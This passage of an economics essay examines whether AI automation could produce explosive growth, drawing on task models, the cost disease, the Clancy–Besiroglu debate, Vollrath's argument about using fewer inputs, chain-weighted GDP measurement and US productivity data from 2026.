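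Cunningham finds this hard to believe, because the rapid scenario closely resembles his AGI. But in that scenario AI surpasses people at *most* cognitive and physical tasks, and the task model gives very different results when machines can do most tasks than when they can do all of them. If 5% of tasks always need a person and machines become infinitely good at the rest, output rises only 3.6-fold with an elasticity of 0.3. That is growth of about 5% a year if the rise takes 25 years, and close to 30% a year if it takes five. So some of the experts' caution could be consistent with the model, but only if the change is slow.

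Jones and Tonetti suggest that the tasks left after automation would include caring for a confused dementia patient through the night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sport. Rewiring is on the list because it is hard for a robot, and that could change. Sport is there because people may want to watch humans however well machines play. Bayesian Investor replies that tasks that stay with humans because of such preferences are not needed to expand the rest of the economy. A factory can run without professional football, so it is odd to treat football as an essential task in production. Football can still slow growth in the way Vollrath describes if people spend a growing share of their income on it.

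Cunningham doubts that a preference for human workers would hold back output much. It might keep workers' share of income high, but the output of everything else would still double every year. He adds that people have been switching from human-made products to machine-made ones for 200 years, buying furniture from a catalogue instead of a local maker and listening to recordings instead of hiring musicians. This is a good argument against treating the preference as fixed, but over much of the same period spending also moved toward services, many of which still need a lot of labour. If most spending did go to human services, rapid growth in everything else would add little to total growth, for the reason Vollrath gives.

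Davidson suggested to Ben Jones that growth might last longer if one also counted what AI systems and robots consume, since they would have no preference for human workers. Whether their consumption belongs in GDP is partly a matter of definition.

Physical limits apply no matter who does the consuming. Cunningham accepts that limits on land, energy and minerals must eventually stop growth, and Taylor notes that AI will not create more of them. How long explosive growth could last depends on how far away these limits are. Output could grow at 30% a year for about 17 years if they allow 100 times today's output, and for about 26 years if they allow 1,000 times. A century of growth at that rate would make people roughly 250 billion times richer, as Ben Jones calculated, and almost any physical limit would rule that out.

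## Productivity gains that do not appear as growth

The task model describes how much an economy could produce. In his July 2023 post, Vollrath pointed out that people may not want to turn every improvement in technology into more output. He was commenting on a debate that the magazine Asterisk had published a month earlier.

### The debate between Clancy and Besiroglu

*The Great Inflection* is a discussion between Clancy, the economist who wrote about *Fully Grown*, and Tamay Besiroglu, then associate director of Epoch AI. They considered what would happen to growth if AI could do most or all of the work people do. They defined explosive growth as ten times the past century's rate, sustained for at least a decade. For income per person that means about 20% a year, a lower threshold than Davidson's 30%. Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65% if such AI arrived, and Clancy put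 it at 10% to 20%.

Like Davidson, Besiroglu argued that AI workers would remove population's limit on growth, because they run on chips, which money can buy quickly. He accepted that tasks are complements, but thought that a few bottlenecks would not stop explosive growth. Even if AI could only ever do three quarters of all tasks, he expected output to rise 10-fold to 100-fold.

The task model partly supports him. Suppose people start out doing every task, then machines become plentiful at three quarters of them and everyone moves to the remaining quarter. Output rises 16-fold with an elasticity of 0.5, but only about sevenfold with an elasticity of 0.3. Besiroglu also thought growth would probably be explosive even if the change took decades. That is harder to support, because a 16-fold rise means growth of 20% a year over 15 years but only about 10% over 30.

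Clancy replied that machines had long been taking over work on the docks, on assembly lines and in calculation, and US income per person had kept growing at about 2% a year. He expected "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow AI down as well. Crops take time to grow, drug trials have to wait for diseases to progress, many professions require a licence, and people still go to concerts although they can listen to recordings. Besiroglu thought that a richer world could shorten many of these delays, for example by launching dozens of rocket designs at once instead of one a year. Clancy found this speculative. He said that any industry without such obstacles would probably become cheap and end up as only a small share of GDP, which is also Vollrath's argument about spending shares.

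### Producing the same with less

Vollrath agreed with Clancy's conclusion, but in his post he added an argument that neither of them had discussed. When productivity rises, people can produce more with the same inputs or the same amount with fewer inputs.

Vollrath's example is farming, where a machine already uses AI to identify weeds and a laser to kill them. If AI eventually made farming ten times as productive, farmers could keep using all their land and grow ten times as much food. But the world already grows enough food for everyone, so they might instead grow the same amount on a tenth of the land, freeing the rest. Vollrath thinks this would be a massive environmental success. He uses the example to show that an amazing technology can add little or nothing to GDP.

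This argument differs from the cost disease, in which workers who leave the improved industry make something else, so all inputs stay in use. In the farming example, people use fewer inputs, so output doesn't grow. That could happen even in an economy with only one product, where spending can't shift to anything else.

The argument holds only if the freed inputs stay idle or go to uses that GDP doesn't count. Suppose farming accounts for 2% of output and uses 2% of the economy's land, labour and equipment. A tenfold productivity gain with no change in food output then frees 1.8% of all inputs. If they are as productive elsewhere as the inputs already there, total output rises by 1.8%. If the land returns to forest and the workers retire, total output doesn't rise.

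Land may well stay idle, but most of the people who left American farms found other work. When farming was half the economy, the same tenfold gain would have freed 45% of all inputs and could have raised total output by 45%.

People have also taken some of their gains as shorter hours, and Vollrath relied on this in his 2021 review of Davidson's report. If productivity grew by 30% a year and only a third of that reached wages, real pay would double about every seven years. Someone who started work at 21 would earn four times as much at 35, and could retire. Vollrath wrote that if people responded to a 30% rise in productivity by cutting their inputs by 30%, world output would not grow. (A cut of 23% would be enough.)

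But people can't keep cutting their hours for long. Going from a 40-hour week to a 15-hour week offsets less than four years of productivity growth at 30% a year. After ten years, people would have to work only about three hours a week to keep output constant.

Shorter hours also matter less if machines do the work. Davidson raised this in their correspondence, and Vollrath answered that people might then choose to own less capital, since one family can use only so many robot servants. Davidson asked whether people would still build huge numbers of robots to do medical research. Vollrath agreed that they might, because he would always want more health but not always more butlers. This is a large concession, because if people want an unlimited amount of even one thing that robots can help provide, they have a reason to keep the freed inputs in use.

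### What real GDP can miss

In *Beware arguments from cost disease*, Dominic Coey (2025) argues that if an amazing technology need not raise GDP much, slow growth is also weak evidence that little has changed. He imagines an economy that produces only houses and code, where only programmers become more productive. The cost disease pulls growth toward zero, yet code becomes extraordinarily abundant, and Coey thinks people could be massively richer. He compares this to the history of lighting, where Nordhaus found huge improvements that mostly did not show up in GDP.

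Coey is right that a low growth rate can follow a large gain. But in the simplest version of his example, people want one unit of code with every house, so they can never have more than twice as much of either as they started with. If people are more flexible about the mix, the gain can be larger, but GDP then grows quickly while the gain is taking place. Coey accepts in a footnote that growth added up over time tracks living standards if rich and poor people divide their spending in the same way. GDP growth is a poor guide to living standards when tastes change with income, or when statisticians miss new products and better quality, as they did with lighting.

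Measured growth also depends on which year's prices are used. In the earlier two-product economy with an elasticity of 0.5, people after ten years consume 62 times as much of A and about twice as much of B. Total output rises 32-fold at first-year prices but only doubles at last-year prices. Statistical agencies avoid choosing a single year by updating the prices regularly and linking the yearly growth rates, a method called chain-weighting. This gives a 3.8-fold rise, which is also the best measure of how much better off people are in this example.

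Chain-weighting can still give strange results. The Stanford economist Philip Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, describes an economy with one good, whose output grows by 2% a year. A breakthrough then automates all production and makes a second good possible. For 14 years, productivity in both goods grows by 30% a year. People already have enough of the first good that they spend all of the increase on the second, so the first good's share of spending falls to 1/67. After that, productivity in the first good doubles every year, but productivity in the second stops improving. GDP now grows by 100%/67, or about 1.5% a year, slower than before automation. Without the second good, GDP would be growing by 100% a year, although people would be worse off.

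Trammell distinguishes this from the cost disease because the good that slows growth is new. Even if AI rapidly increased the output of everything people buy today, products that don't exist yet could slow growth later. Vollrath had listed new products among what could keep growth high. In Trammell's example, the new good first keeps growth high and then slows it.

In a comment on the post, Jess Riedel objected that this is still basically the cost disease. The same slowdown occurs if the second good is available from the beginning and people want it only once they are richer. That seems correct, and it means the example depends more on people's tastes than on automation or new inventions.

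The example also includes 14 years of explosive growth, during which output rises about 67-fold. Trammell says one could add more new goods so that GDP never grows quickly, but he doesn't consider this a very strong reason to expect slow growth. He thinks it much more likely than not that sufficiently advanced AI would eventually push world growth above 10% a year.

More broadly, Vollrath argues that no single number can describe how much people consume. On Epoch AI's podcast *Epoch After Hours*, he gave the example of an economy that produces only horses. People there would rather have ten horses than five, but perhaps no number of horses would make them as well off as a middle-class American today. Yet if measured consumption doubles whenever the number of horses doubles, an economy with enough horses will have higher measured consumption than modern America.

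Going back to fixed prices wouldn't solve the problem. Riedel notes that a transistor cost about $1,000 in 1949 and that factories now make almost 10²¹ of them a year. At 1949 prices, those transistors alone would be worth about ten billion times the world's actual output.

Trammell has also tried measuring automation directly. He traces each dollar a customer spends back through the supply chain to see how much goes to the owners of capital and how much to workers. If all of it went to capital, the product could be made without workers. He found that these shares had hardly changed in the United States. For semiconductors, the split stayed at about half and half, though the data come out only every five years. This suggests that automation had not yet gone very far, regardless of what GDP leaves out.

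### US productivity in 2026

AI has become far more capable since Vollrath wrote his post, but US productivity growth has not clearly risen. Output per hour in businesses outside farming grew by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gave 2.2% for the year to the second quarter, and in March the bureau had put the average for the current business cycle at 2.2%.

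Productivity growth looks better in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives an annualized rate of 3.6%, with only 0.3% in manufacturing. But quarterly rates vary a lot. The rate was 5.2% in the third quarter of 2025 and, by the first estimate, 1.4% in the second quarter of 2026.

These figures fit Vollrath's account of the cost disease. AI may have made some kinds of work much cheaper while hardly changing the services on which people spend most of their money. The figures also fit slow adoption by firms, in which case AI would not yet have done much even for the products it could improve. Summarizing Charles Jones's article, Timothy Taylor writes on Conversable Economist that organizational and political change can itself be a bottleneck, and that large effects would take a few decades.

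Industry-level data could help distinguish these explanations. If the cost disease is the reason, some products should have become much cheaper, and people should be buying far more of them while spending a smaller share of their money on them. If slow adoption is the reason, prices and quantities should have changed little. Total productivity can't show which explanation is right, but it puts a rough limit on the gains so far. Software is about 2% of US GDP, so a 50% rise in its productivity in one year would add about one percentage point to overall growth. A few gains of that size should be visible in the total, unless other industries slowed down or the price statistics failed to record them.

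Vollrath's argument about using fewer inputs explains the figures less well. If people were using AI to do the same work in fewer hours, output per hour would rise quickly even if GDP didn't grow. Only savings in other inputs, such as land, could leave output per hour unchanged.

The figures are also weak evidence against Besiroglu's forecast, which was about AI that can do most or all human work, including physical work. He and Clancy agreed that explosive growth would most likely require automation to speed up or become complete.

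Vollrath does not seem to have commented on any of this. The 2023 post was still the newest on his blog in September 2025, and a limited search found no later statement by him on AI and growth, though he may have discussed the subject in a talk or interview.
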